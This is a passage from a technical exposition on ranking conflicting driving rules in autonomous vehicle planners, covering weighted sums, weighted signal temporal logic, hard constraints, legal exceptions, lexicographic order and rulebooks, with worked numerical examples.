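A weight determines how much of one violation the planner will accept to avoid a given amount of another. Suppose the collision score has weight $w$ and the discomfort score has weight 1. One trajectory is perfectly comfortable but has a collision score of 0.1, so its total is $0.1w$. Another avoids the collision by braking hard, so its total is its discomfort score, $s$. The planner chooses the collision when $s$ exceeds $0.1w$. This threshold is 100 if $w$ is 1,000 and 100,000 if $w$ is a million. A larger weight raises the threshold, but for any finite weight there is a discomfort score above which the planner chooses the collision.

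Whether a vehicle reaches that threshold depends on the situation. Suppose $w$ is 1,000 and hard braking adds 3 units of discomfort per passenger. A car with one passenger brakes, because 3 is far below the threshold of 100. A bus with 40 passengers and the same weights scores 120 for braking, so it accepts the collision. Halder and colleagues count this dependence on the scenario among the main drawbacks of weights, along with the work of scaling and tuning them.

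Wongpiromsarn argues in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that tuning the weights cannot solve the problem, because safety remains one factor among others. She adds that a single total hides the trade-off. If the chosen trajectory scored 99 and the rejected one 100, an investigator cannot tell from those numbers which rule made the difference.

Weights allow some compromises but rule out others. Suppose a highway has a 65 mph limit, and a car must drive at 75 mph or more to keep up with traffic. At a speed $v$ between the two, the car exceeds the limit by $v - 65$ and falls short of the traffic by $75 - v$. The weighted total $w(v-65) + (75-v)$ changes at a constant rate as $v$ rises, so the best speed is always 65 or 75, except when $w = 1$ and all speeds tie. If the engineer squares both scores, 70 mph becomes the best speed at $w = 1$. If she takes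 their square roots, no weight selects 70. Halder and colleagues mention the general limit, which is that a weighted sum cannot find compromises in regions where the curve of best available trade-offs is not convex.

### Weights large enough to preserve a ranking

A defender of weights can reply that real scores have limits. Suppose the lower-ranked scores, multiplied by their weights, never add up to more than $M$. Suppose also that two trajectories with different scores on the top rule always differ by at least $d$. If $x$ beats $y$ on the top rule, then

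$$J(y) - J(x) \geq wd - M,$$

which is positive whenever $w > M/d$. Nothing below the top rule can then reverse the decision. If the bus holds at most 80 passengers, $M$ is 240. With a collision score that is either 0 or 1, any weight above 240 puts avoiding a collision strictly first. With a collision score that moves in steps of 0.1, the weight must exceed 2,400.

The reply fails when the top score can take any value, because then no smallest difference $d$ exists. If a trajectory reduces discomfort by 10 units but worsens the collision score by 0.1, $w$ must exceed 100 for the planner to reject it. If it worsens the collision score by only 0.001, $w$ must exceed 10,000. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues make the general point in *Lexicographic Descent* that a large enough weight exists for each pair of trajectories, but usually no single weight works for all of them. Their planner therefore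 changes the weights as it searches.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, guarantee a smallest difference by ranking trajectories on pass-or-fail verdicts. With three rules, passing the first is worth 4 points, the second 2 and the third 1. A trajectory that passes only the first rule beats one that passes both of the others, by 4 points to 3. The planner itself maximises a related reward,

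$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, and $\mathrm{step}(\rho_i)$ is 0 if $\rho_i$ is negative and 1 otherwise. The constant $a$ must be greater than 2, and every $\rho_i$ must lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. With three rules and $a = 2.01$, passing the first rule earns 8.12. Passing the other two earns 6.05, and the second term can add an advantage of at most 2.01, which makes 8.06. The first rule therefore still wins, though narrowly.

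The second term breaks ties between trajectories that pass and fail the same rules, and it weights every rule equally. Suppose the two rules are collision avoidance and comfort, and two trajectories both collide. One has robustness values of −0.2 for collision avoidance and 0.1 for comfort, and the other has −0.5 and 0.6. Their averages are −0.05 and 0.05, so the planner chooses the worse collision because the ride is smoother. Veer and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of tie-breaker to the designer, but in an emergency where every option fails the top rule, the tie-breaker alone determines which trajectory the planner chooses.

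### Weighted Signal Temporal Logic

An engineer can also put weights inside a formula. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each moment in the window of an "always" or "eventually". The weights can change the size of the robustness score but never its sign, so a trajectory satisfies the weighted formula exactly when it satisfies the ordinary one.

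In their weighted version of standard robustness, each part of an "and" has a share $\bar p_i$ of the total weight. The score of a violated part is multiplied by $\bar p_i$, and the score of a satisfied part by $1 - \bar p_i$. The smallest product is the score of the whole. In one of their examples, staying above 1 has weight 4 and staying below 3 has weight 2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. A signal that breaks both requirements by 0.25 gets

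$$\min\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot(-0.25),\; \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot(-0.25)\right) \approx -0.167,$$

and the more important requirement determines the result. A signal that meets both by 0.25 scores 0.083, and again the more important one decides, because multiplying by $1 - 2/3$ has made its margin the smaller.

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, use a simpler definition that multiplies every part by its weight:

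$$r(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min(w_1 r(\varphi_1),\; w_2 r(\varphi_2)).$$

This score treats violations much as before, but a larger weight now increases the margin of a satisfied requirement, so that margin is less likely to be the minimum. If two requirements have weights of 4 and 2 and each has a margin of 0.25, the weighted margins are 1 and 0.5, so the requirement with the smaller weight sets the score. An engineer who reads "weight" as "importance" would misjudge how this score ranks compliant trajectories.

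Weighted STL helps choose a trajectory when none satisfies every requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach a goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area that fills the lane. One trajectory drives through the blocked area and another leaves the lane. Under a weighted form of AGM robustness, each scores −0.25 on the requirement it breaks. With a weight of 1 for reaching the goal, 2 for avoiding the blocked area and 1 for keeping the lane, driving through the blocked area scores −0.125 overall and leaving the lane scores −0.0625, so the car leaves its lane. With equal weights, the two trajectories tie.

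Weights on moments can also express a preference for finishing sooner. Mehdipour and colleagues compared three signals that each met an "eventually" requirement and had the same unweighted AGM score, 0.375. When each later moment counted half as much as the one before, the scores became 0.133, 0.300 and 0.666, which rewarded the planner for finishing early.

None of this removes the exchange rate. Under the simpler definition, a collision breach of 0.1 with weight $w$ scores $-0.1w$, and a discomfort breach of $s$ with weight 1 scores $-s$. The planner therefore accepts the collision once $s$ exceeds $0.1w$, as it would with a weighted sum.

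Some preferences cannot be expressed with any choice of weights. Karagulle and colleagues take the formula "$x \geq 0$ and $y \geq 0$" and four signals with $(x, y)$ values of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Weighting the formula can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings of these signals. Each signal's score is the smaller of its weighted $x$ and $y$ values. Along the list, $x$ falls and $y$ rises, so the score rises to a peak and then falls. No choice of weights can therefore rank both the first and last signals above the two in the middle.

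Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" leaves its logical meaning unchanged but gives it enough separate weights to produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" does not help. When engineers fail to learn weights from people's rankings of example trajectories, the cause may therefore be how the formula is written, and in that case more data will not fix the problem.

### Hard and soft constraints

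Engineers can make safety a hard constraint, which every acceptable trajectory must satisfy, and treat comfort and punctuality as soft constraints, which the planner satisfies as well as it can. The planner discards every trajectory that breaks a hard constraint, then picks the one with the lowest weighted total of soft scores from the rest. It therefore cannot accept a collision in exchange for greater comfort.

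The method cannot choose between trajectories when all of them break a hard constraint. In the earlier example, a car cannot stop before it reaches a pedestrian and cannot swerve because of an oncoming truck. If "never hit anyone" is a hard constraint, the planner rejects both braking and holding speed, even though braking halves the impact speed. Wongpiromsarn makes the same objection in the Iowa State article. Engineers often replace the hard constraint with a very large penalty so that the software always returns an answer, but this brings back the weighted sum.

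Another response, described by Halder and colleagues, is a chain of fallbacks. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every requirement, and a repair step may try to fix a failed attempt. If no such trajectory is found, a third planner looks for the least bad violation. A safety operator or an automatic checker should approve its choice, and without approval the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This last step assumes that such a manoeuvre exists, but the car between the pedestrian and the truck has none.

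The division into hard and soft also appears in requirements written for human readers. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) presents a structured form of English for systems that adapt while they run. It separates invariants, which must always hold, from requirements that the system may temporarily loosen. Traditional requirements state what a system "SHALL" do, and RELAX adds phrases such as "AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE" and "AS MANY AS POSSIBLE" to those that can be loosened.

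*RELAX* gives the example of an office that must synchronise the contact lists on Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes after that. A network fault makes this requirement impossible to meet. The relaxed version requires synchronisation as early as possible after she enters and at intervals as close as possible to 30 minutes. It also specifies the information the system needs (Alice's location), the sensors that can provide it, and how their readings relate to her actual location.

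The relaxed phrases get their meaning from fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For instance, a triangular curve for "roughly 2" gives 2.0 a degree of 1, 2.25 a degree of 0.5 and anything above 2.5 a degree of 0. For "as close as possible to 30 minutes", the degree is 1 at exactly 30 minutes and falls on either side. Whittle and colleagues chose fuzzy logic over probability because a probability measures how likely synchronisation is by a certain time, not whether that time is early enough.

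RELAX gives little help when two relaxed requirements compete. In one example, a smart home monitors the diet of Mary, a 65-year-old with high blood pressure, and its fridge should recognise as many food packages as possible. The specification records that relaxing this requirement harms diet monitoring but helps save energy and speed up emergency alarms. It does not record how much diet monitoring the home may give up for a faster alarm.

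The invariants are not necessarily the most important requirements either. In the RELAX procedure, a requirement also stays invariant if the engineers writing it find no uncertainty that could prevent the system from meeting it. If they overlook one, a minor requirement may end up absolute even though the system cannot meet it.

Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, prepare fallback specifications in advance. Their example is a household robot that should serve a person with memory loss quickly while moving slowly. The speed limit can take six values and the time limit ten, which gives 60 specifications. One specification is a weakening of another if it permits everything the other permits. For example, a specification with a speed limit of 5 and a time limit of 8 has five weakenings, including one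 that allows a ninth time step and one that allows a speed of 6.

For each specification, software calculates the probability that the robot completes its task, assuming the robot always chooses the best available action. The designer then picks from the strictest specifications that reach a chosen probability. This replaces one hard limit with a graded series, but it does not settle how much extra speed is worth one time step. Neither "speed at most 2, time at most 8" nor "speed at most 4, time at most 4" is a weaker version of the other, so a person still has to choose between them.

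### Exceptions written into rules

Lawmakers usually handle conflicts with the word "unless". In temporal logic, "do not cross the line unless a person is in the lane" becomes

$$G(\textit{cross} \rightarrow \textit{person}),$$

which means that at every moment when the car is over the line, a person is in its lane. Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds by default but gives way when an exception applies.

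In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) encode part of the British Highway Code in this style. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog. The vehicle queries the rules before acting. For example, if it has detected a red light and checks whether it may enter the junction, the answer is no.

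Sartor and Wyner distinguish exceptions that are part of the law, such as those for emergency vehicles, from violations committed for a good reason, as when an ordinary car moves past a red light to let an ambulance through. A roadside camera detects only that the car passed the light, so the car sends its reasons to a program called the validator, which decides, as a police officer or judge would, whether to impose a penalty. Each penalty deducts points, and a vehicle with few points left becomes less likely to break rules. Two cars in identical situations may therefore act differently because one has more penalties, which would be hard to justify if a life were at stake.

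Exceptions can express distinctions that a fixed order of importance cannot. For example, a fire engine may pass a red light on its way to a fire but not on its way back. The red light is equally important on both trips, but whether the fire engine must stop depends on the circumstances.

The more obvious of the approach's two weaknesses in settling conflicts is the number of exceptions it needs. Sartor and Wyner concede that no list of abnormal situations can be complete, so their rules include a general "abnormal situation" condition that the vehicle can satisfy by supplying its own reasons. Halder and colleagues call it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination of conflicting requirements. Twelve driving rules, for example, form 66 pairs that might conflict and 4,096 combinations of kept and broken rules, while a ranking of the same rules is a list of twelve items.

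The other weakness of an exception is that it switches the rule off. If a person is in the lane, the formula above permits the car to cross the line by one metre or three, for as long as the person is there. In a ranking, a lower rule stays in force even when a more important one overrides it, so the car should still cross as little as possible. Adding a limit of one metre to the exception would only partly help, because the formula would give no guidance if the car needed to cross by 1.1 metres.

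*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) combines exceptions with priorities. It gives each type of situation its own hierarchy of rules, so the rules still apply when a lane is blocked, but their order can differ from the order on an open road. The software learns to drive from rewards, and a coefficient between 0 and 1 scales the reward for each level of the hierarchy. These coefficients are weights, so many small rewards can outweigh a large one unless the numbers satisfy a condition like $w > M/d$.

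### Strict ranking and Debreu's theorem

A lexicographic order compares trajectories on a lower rule only when they tie on all higher ones, so it doesn't require deciding how many joules should count as much as one metre. Changing the unit of any score doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. When the car has to hit either the pedestrian or the truck, the order still ranks the less severe impact as better, as long as the collision rule gives that impact a lower score.

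Since planners usually minimise a single number, an engineer might hope to find a formula, more sophisticated than a weighted sum, that reproduces the order exactly. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no such formula exists for two scores that can each be any real number. The proof assumes that there is a function $u$ for which $u(x) < u(y)$ exactly when $x$ ranks ahead of $y$, and derives a contradiction:

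1. For every number $a$, the pair $(a, 0)$ ranks ahead of $(a, 1)$, so $u(a,0) < u(a,1)$. These two values mark the ends of an interval.
2. If $a < b$, then $(a, 1)$ ranks ahead of $(b, 0)$, because the first score decides. Hence $u(a,1) < u(b,0)$, and the interval for $a$ lies entirely below the interval for $b$.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, each number $a$ gets a different one.
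4. Fractions can be arranged in an endless numbered list, but real numbers cannot, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. There are not enough fractions to give every real number its own.

The theorem covers every function, including discontinuous ones, but it does not apply if the top score takes only discrete values. For example, if the collision score $n$ is a whole number and the discomfort score $c$ can be arbitrarily large, then $n + c/(1+c)$ reproduces the order exactly, because the second term is always less than 1. This version of the $M/d$ argument needs no limit on discomfort.

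Halder and colleagues make their scores separate by dividing each range of violations into numbered intervals. In an example with a broken-down vehicle, a collision scores 0 or 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and lane departure 0 to 3. Their single score is

$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}.$$

The two lower rules add at most $4 \cdot 6 + 3 = 27$, which is less than the 32 for a collision. A trajectory that overtakes and returns to its lane scores 5, one that stays behind the vehicle scores 20, and one that hits it scores 48. The multipliers are powers of two, so a computer can store each rule's score in its own group of binary digits and later read the scores back to identify which rule decided, which an ordinary weighted total doesn't allow.

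### When tiny differences decide

The main objection to strict ranking is that continuous scores rarely tie exactly, so the rules below the top one rarely affect the choice. Halder and colleagues compare a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the second with one that scores 3.006 and 2. The first wins because its score on the top rule is lower, although the difference of 0.001 may be smaller than the error of the sensors.

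How much this matters depends on how the rules define their scores. Every trajectory that fully complies with a rule gets a violation score of zero, so on an ordinary drive many trajectories tie on collisions and the choice depends on the next rule. The objection matters when every trajectory breaks the top rule, or when a rule has no threshold for full compliance. Lane centring, for example, has no such threshold, so if it ranked above comfort, the car could jerk its steering to get a millimetre closer to the centre line.

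One remedy is to treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance, but this can produce a cycle in which every trajectory loses to another. Suppose a car must keep a certain distance from a pedestrian and, less importantly, brake gently. Trajectory A keeps the full distance, B comes 6 centimetres too close and C comes 12 centimetres too close. They exceed the comfortable braking limit by 3, 2 and 1 m/s² respectively. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, A and B tie on distance, as do B and C, so B beats A and C beats B on braking. But A beats C on distance because they differ by 12 centimetres.

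The preferences now form a cycle, with C preferred to B, B to A, and A to C, so they are not transitive and no trajectory is best. A planner that keeps the better of each pair ends with C if it examines them in the order A, B, C, and with A if it examines them in the order C, B, A.

Clipping avoids the circle. The author fixes a threshold $\tau$ and replaces each distance score $r$ with

$$\max(r - \tau,\; 0).$$

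With $\tau$ at 10 centimetres, A and B score 0 and C scores 2. B ranks first because it beats A on comfort, and C ranks last. Clipping keeps the ranking transitive because each trajectory gets its new score before any comparison, and an ordinary lexicographic order then applies to the new scores. With a pairwise tolerance, whether B counts as tied depends on which trajectory it is compared with.

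| Method | Distance scores of A, B, C | Braking scores of A, B, C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | 0, 6, 12 | 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C |
| Pairwise tolerance of 10 | 0, 6, 12 | 3, 2, 1 | None (circle) |
| Clipping at 10 | 0, 0, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | B, A, C |
| Fixed intervals of 10 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C |

The last row uses numbered intervals like those of Halder and colleagues. These also keep the ranking transitive, because each trajectory gets its number without reference to the others. Halder and colleagues reserve the number 0 for full compliance, so A never ties with a trajectory that comes too close. Clipping treats a small breach as no breach, which may suit a comfortable following distance. For collisions with people, however, any threshold beyond the measurement error is hard to defend.

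Thresholds and intervals both leave points where a tiny difference in violation can decide the ranking. With clipping at 10 centimetres, a breach of 12.1 centimetres still loses to one of 12.0, whatever happens on the lower-ranked rules. The threshold sets how much violation is acceptable, not how small a difference is negligible. Intervals ignore small differences within each interval, and their widths can vary. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. But if one interval ends at 5 km/h, then 4.99 and 5.01 km/h fall into different intervals, and that difference of 0.02 km/h outranks any difference on the lower-ranked rules.

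Halder and colleagues used 10,000 random problems with eight ranked requirements to measure how much more violation the planner could allow with intervals than with an exact lexicographic order. The excess fell as they raised the total number of intervals from 8 to 160, which shows that a moderate number of intervals can approximate exact ranking well. Finer intervals may not give better decisions, though, because exact ranking lets a difference of 0.001 determine the planner's choice.

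## Rulebooks: requirements ranked only in part

A strict ranking has to order every pair of requirements, including pairs nobody has a considered opinion on. Almost everyone agrees that avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to a lane, but far fewer people have a view on whether keeping to the lane matters more than leaving a parked van plenty of room. An engineer who must rank every requirement will have to guess, and the planner will then apply that guess as rigidly as the ban on hitting people. Censi and colleagues cite the maxim "good specifications specify little", and rulebooks follow it by letting the engineer leave such pairs unranked.

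### The definition and the comparison

A rule $r$, as before, gives each trajectory $x$ a violation score $r(x)$. A rulebook is a finite set of rules together with a preorder on those rules. This preorder ranks rules, not trajectories. If $r' > r$ means that $r'$ ranks strictly above $r$, the comparison of trajectories is as follows:

$$x \lesssim y \quad\text{if, for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

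In words, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ is worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ is better. It is strictly better if $x \lesssim y$ holds and $y \lesssim x$ does not.

Applying the definition takes two checks. The first is whether, for each rule on which $x$ does worse than $y$, $x$ does better on some rule ranked above it. The second is the same check with the two trajectories swapped. If both checks succeed, the trajectories tie, which Censi and colleagues prove happens only when the two have the same score on every rule. If both fail, the trajectories are incomparable. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, the comparison is lexicographic order.

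Logicians used this comparison before roboticists did. *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* (van Benthem and Grossi, 2011) describes it for properties that an object either has or lacks, and takes it from *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, 2002). The earlier paper proves that this generalised lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preferences that meets certain natural conditions, similar to those Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining the preferences of voters. The theorem concerns methods that use only the order of the options under each preference, so it is not an argument against weighted sums, which also use the sizes of the scores.

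### Equal rank and incomparability

Two rules in a rulebook can be related in one of three ways, and Wongpiromsarn gives a driving example of each. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using the turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal in rank.

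A better score on one rule cannot make up for a worse score on another of equal rank, because only a better score on a strictly higher rule can do that. Consider a rulebook with only two rules, one about the drivable area and one about the lane direction, ranked equally. Trajectory A puts 2 square metres of the car off the road and none on the wrong side, while trajectory B puts none off the road and 3 square metres on the wrong side. Each is worse than the other on one rule, and there is no higher rule, so they are incomparable. They would still be incomparable if A put only 0.01 square metres off the road.

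Merging the two rules into one, for example by adding their scores, allows a trade-off between them. A then scores 2 and B scores 3, so A is better. Wongpiromsarn describes weighted methods as the case in which all rules have equal rank, but under the 2019 definition this is true only after such a merger.

Before any rules are merged, equal rank differs from incomparability in how priorities carry over from one rule to another. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the drivable area, and staying in the drivable area has equal rank with following the lane direction, then by transitivity avoiding collisions also ranks above following the lane direction. If the drivable-area and lane-direction rules were only incomparable, a rule could rank above one of them and have no relation to the other.

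### Why the comparison has no cycles

A planner needs the comparison to be transitive, but *Preference Queries* notes that giving one transitive preference priority over another can produce a comparison that is not transitive. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 10 centimetres, "closer by more than 10 centimetres" and "brakes harder" are each transitive, but giving the first priority over the second produced a cycle.

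Censi and colleagues prove that rulebooks avoid the problem. Suppose $x \lesssim y$ and $y \lesssim z$, but $x$ is worse than $z$ on some rule $r$. They have to show that $x$ is better than $z$ on some rule ranked above $r$.

1. Since $x$ is worse than $z$ on $r$, either $x$ is worse than $y$ there or $y$ is worse than $z$. Take the first case, since the other works the same way. Because $x \lesssim y$, there is a rule $r_0 > r$ on which $x$ is better than $y$.
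2. If $y$ is no worse than $z$ on $r_0$, then $x$ is better than $z$ on $r_0$, and the search is over.
3. Otherwise $y$ is worse than $z$ on $r_0$. Because $y \lesssim z$, there is a rule $r_1 > r_0$ on which $y$ is better than $z$.
4. If $x$ is no worse than $y$ on $r_1$, then $x$ is better than $z$ on $r_1$, and the search is over. Otherwise $x$ is worse than $y$ on $r_1$, which leads to a still higher rule $r_2$ on which $x$ is better than $y$, and the argument returns to step 2.

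The search moves to a strictly higher rule each time, so it never repeats a rule. Since a rulebook has finitely many rules, the search must end, and it can end only at a rule on which $x$ is better than $z$.

With infinitely many rules, the search might never end. Take an endless list of rules in which each ranks above the one before it, and let three trajectories have these scores:

| Rules | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
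|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 3rd, 5th and so on | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Whenever $x$ is worse than $y$ on a rule, $x$ is better on the next higher-ranked rule, so $x \lesssim y$. For the same reason, $y \lesssim z$. But $x$ is worse than $z$ on every rule, so $x \lesssim z$ is false.

Steps 2 and 4 also depend on exact comparison of numbers, which is why a pairwise tolerance breaks the argument.

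### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate partial ranking with a car that meets an obstacle on its route and has four candidate trajectories. The obstacle blocks trajectory a. Trajectory b stays within the lane but passes close to the obstacle. Trajectories c and d leave enough room but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. Three of the four rules score each trajectory 0 or 1, and the fourth scores it by path length.

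| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

In their rulebook, blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. The four trajectories form six pairs:

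| Pair | First is worse on | Second is worse on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and a | Length | Blockage | b is better |
| c and a | Lane keeping, length | Blockage, clearance | c is better |
| d and a | Lane keeping, length | Blockage, clearance | d is better |
| c and d | Nothing | Length | c is better |
| b and c | Clearance | Lane keeping, length | Incomparable |
| b and d | Clearance | Lane keeping, length | Incomparable |

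Trajectory b is longer than a, but it is better on blockage, which ranks above length, so b is better overall. Neither b nor c is better than the other. Trajectory b has worse clearance than c, and the only rule ranked above clearance is blockage, on which they tie. Its shorter path doesn't make up for this, because length ranks below clearance. Trajectory c leaves its lane, and it is no better than b on any rule ranked above lane keeping.

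Trajectories b and c are therefore both optimal, meaning that no other trajectory is strictly better than either. Treating incomparable trajectories as tied would be a mistake, because a planner might then follow d instead of b, even though c is strictly better than d.

Ranking lane keeping against clearance determines the order of the two pairs that were still unranked. From best to worst, the order is b, c, d, a if lane keeping comes first and c, d, b, a if clearance does. In both cases, c stays ahead of d and a stays last.

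Censi and colleagues also ran both versions on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. They replaced the 0-or-1 clearance score with the missing distance, $\max(0, C_0 - l)$, where $C_0$ is the required gap and $l$ is the smallest sideways distance to the vehicle. With lane keeping first, the planned path kept the whole car in its lane but passed too close to the vehicle. With clearance first, the path crossed the lane boundary. The versions differed only in the order of two neighbouring rules, and the effect of swapping them was easy to predict, which is less often true of adjusting weights.

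Graded scores allow compromises between the two. Suppose the required gap is 1 metre and the car would have 0.4 metres if it stayed in its lane. If it moves $s$ metres over the line, its lane-keeping score is $s$ and its clearance score is $0.6 - s$. If the two rules are unranked, every $s$ from 0 to 0.6 is optimal. As with the speeds on the 65 mph highway, a strict ranking leaves only one end of that range optimal, while merging the squared scores selects the midpoint, $s = 0.3$.

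### Refining a rulebook

An author who wants to build on an existing rulebook needs to know which changes are safe. Censi and colleagues allow three operations:

- **Adding a priority** ranks one existing rule above another, as when clearance goes above lane keeping.
- **Merging equal rules** replaces two rules of equal rank with a single one. Its score must rise whenever either original score rises and the other stays the same, as a weighted sum does.
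- **Adding a rule at the bottom** places a new rule below all the others.

They prove that each operation preserves strict preferences, so if $x$ was strictly better than $y$ before the change, it still is afterwards. When a priority is added, every rule on which $x$ was worse still has a higher rule on which $x$ was better, because the old priorities remain. The two trajectories cannot have become tied, because their scores still differ. When a rule is added at the bottom, $x$ may be worse on it, but $x$ was better on some older rule, which ranks above the new one. Ties can break, because two trajectories that tied on all the old rules may differ on the new one, which is the purpose of adding it.

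Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier preferences. In the obstacle example, c is better than d because it is shorter. Suppose there is a new rule about leaving room for someone to open the stationary vehicle's door, and only d leaves enough. If the new rule ranks above path length, d becomes better than c. If the new rule is incomparable with path length, c and d become incomparable, and a later merger of the two rules could put either one ahead. If the new rule ranks below path length, c remains better than d.

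The theorem is therefore less useful for safety rules than for rules about comfort or driving style, which can go at the bottom. A rule written after an accident usually belongs near the top, where the theorem does not apply, so engineers have to recheck every preference they relied on.

Merging has a cost of its own, because it brings back an exchange rate between violations. Censi and colleagues tested this with a car that had to turn left at an intersection and needed to reach the left lane first, while a stationary vehicle kept it from changing lanes at a proper distance. They merged two rules into

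$$\zeta(x) + c\,\tau(x),$$

where $\zeta$ measures how far inside a set distance from the intersection the car changed lanes, and $\tau$ measures how much its heading differed from that of the lane. The planned path changed with the constant $c$. A higher value favours a gentler turn, even if the car then crosses closer to the intersection. Somebody still has to choose $c$, as with any weight. But the merged rule ranked below blockage, so no value of $c$ could make the car prefer a blocked path. The exchange rate applied only to the two rules that the engineers had decided to trade against each other.

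Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, extend the three operations. Their version merges incomparable rules directly and can append a whole set of ranked rules at the bottom in one step. They also show how to test proposed priorities. The rulebook's author combines them with the old ones and adds every priority that follows by transitivity. If the result contains no cycle, it is the least restrictive ranking that includes all the old and new priorities. Suppose, for example, that blockage already ranks above lane keeping. An amendment that puts lane keeping above clearance and clearance above blockage then creates a cycle, and the rulebook's author has to drop one of the new priorities or reopen an old one.

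### Dividing the work between lawmakers and manufacturers

Because of the refinement theorem, several bodies can write one specification in stages. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Konstantin Slutsky, one of the 2019 authors, gives a simpler example in Iowa State University's article. A law might require that avoiding harm to people or property rank above everything else, but leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the curb. One manufacturer could then rank staying in the lane higher, while another could choose the opposite order. Aptiv, nuTonomy's parent company, recommends a similar division in its statement *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, with an agreed set of prioritised principles for everyone and a driving style that varies by manufacturer.

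A manufacturer can keep adding priorities until every pair of rules is ranked. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on the fact that any rulebook can be refined into a strict ranking without contradicting an earlier preference, and that whatever is optimal under the strict ranking is also optimal under the original. The second part follows from the first because any trajectory strictly better than the chosen one under the lawmaker's rulebook would also be strictly better under the manufacturer's, so the planner would not have made that choice. An investigator can therefore check a car's decision against the public part of the ranking without knowing the manufacturer's additions.

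The rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGS, are a legal example of a partial ranking. Lercher and colleagues point out that COLREGS rank avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the rules for particular encounters. Those encounter rules cover only two vessels at a time and are not ranked against each other. For example, a vessel that is being overtaken must hold its course and speed, but if a third vessel is crossing its path, it may also have to turn to starboard to give way. It cannot do both, and neither duty has priority. This matters for autonomous ships because an international code adopted in 2026 requires them to follow COLREGS.

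Lercher and colleagues turn the legal ranking into a rulebook for each vessel and require that every operator's own ranking refine it. They call a joint outcome legal if each vessel breaks the law as little as possible, given what the others do. They prove that operators' private additions can only select among legal outcomes. In seven test encounters with two to four vessels, they traced every violation either to a conflicting rule of higher or incomparable priority that forced it or to the vessel having no manoeuvre that could satisfy the rule. In every case they tested, they could also use public information alone to identify vessels that departed from the legal ranking.

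Where two rules are incomparable, no gain on one compensates for a loss on the other, so the public ranking allows every optimal trade-off between them, even a lopsided one. Suppose one path past a parked van leaves a gap 1 centimetre too small, and another leaves the full gap but takes the car a metre into the next lane. If lawmakers haven't ranked clearance against lane keeping, both paths are acceptable, although most people would think the second a poor trade-off. To exclude the second path, a lawmaker has to rank the two rules, merge them, or allow a small shortfall in clearance before the violation score rises above zero.

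Manufacturers may also learn parts of their rules from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the required gap $C_0$ from local traffic, so that the car fits in with local drivers. They argue that this cannot compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules rank above clearance. This is true only for dangers that the safety rules cover. If the top rule counts only collisions, and the car learns from the data that 10 centimetres is a normal gap, then passing a cyclist at 10 centimetres breaks no rule.

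### An unavoidable collision

In the most contentious of the 2019 experiments, the car could not avoid a crash. The Renault Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s when the researchers made two vehicles appear in the planner's input about 12 metres ahead, both approaching at 1.0 m/s. One was in the car's own lane, driving against the direction of traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 m/s². At that rate the car needs $9.5^2 / (2 \cdot 3.5) \approx 12.9$ metres to stop, so it would have hit even a stationary vehicle. Because the vehicle in its lane was approaching, the two would have met after about 1.5 seconds, with the car still moving at roughly 4.1 m/s.

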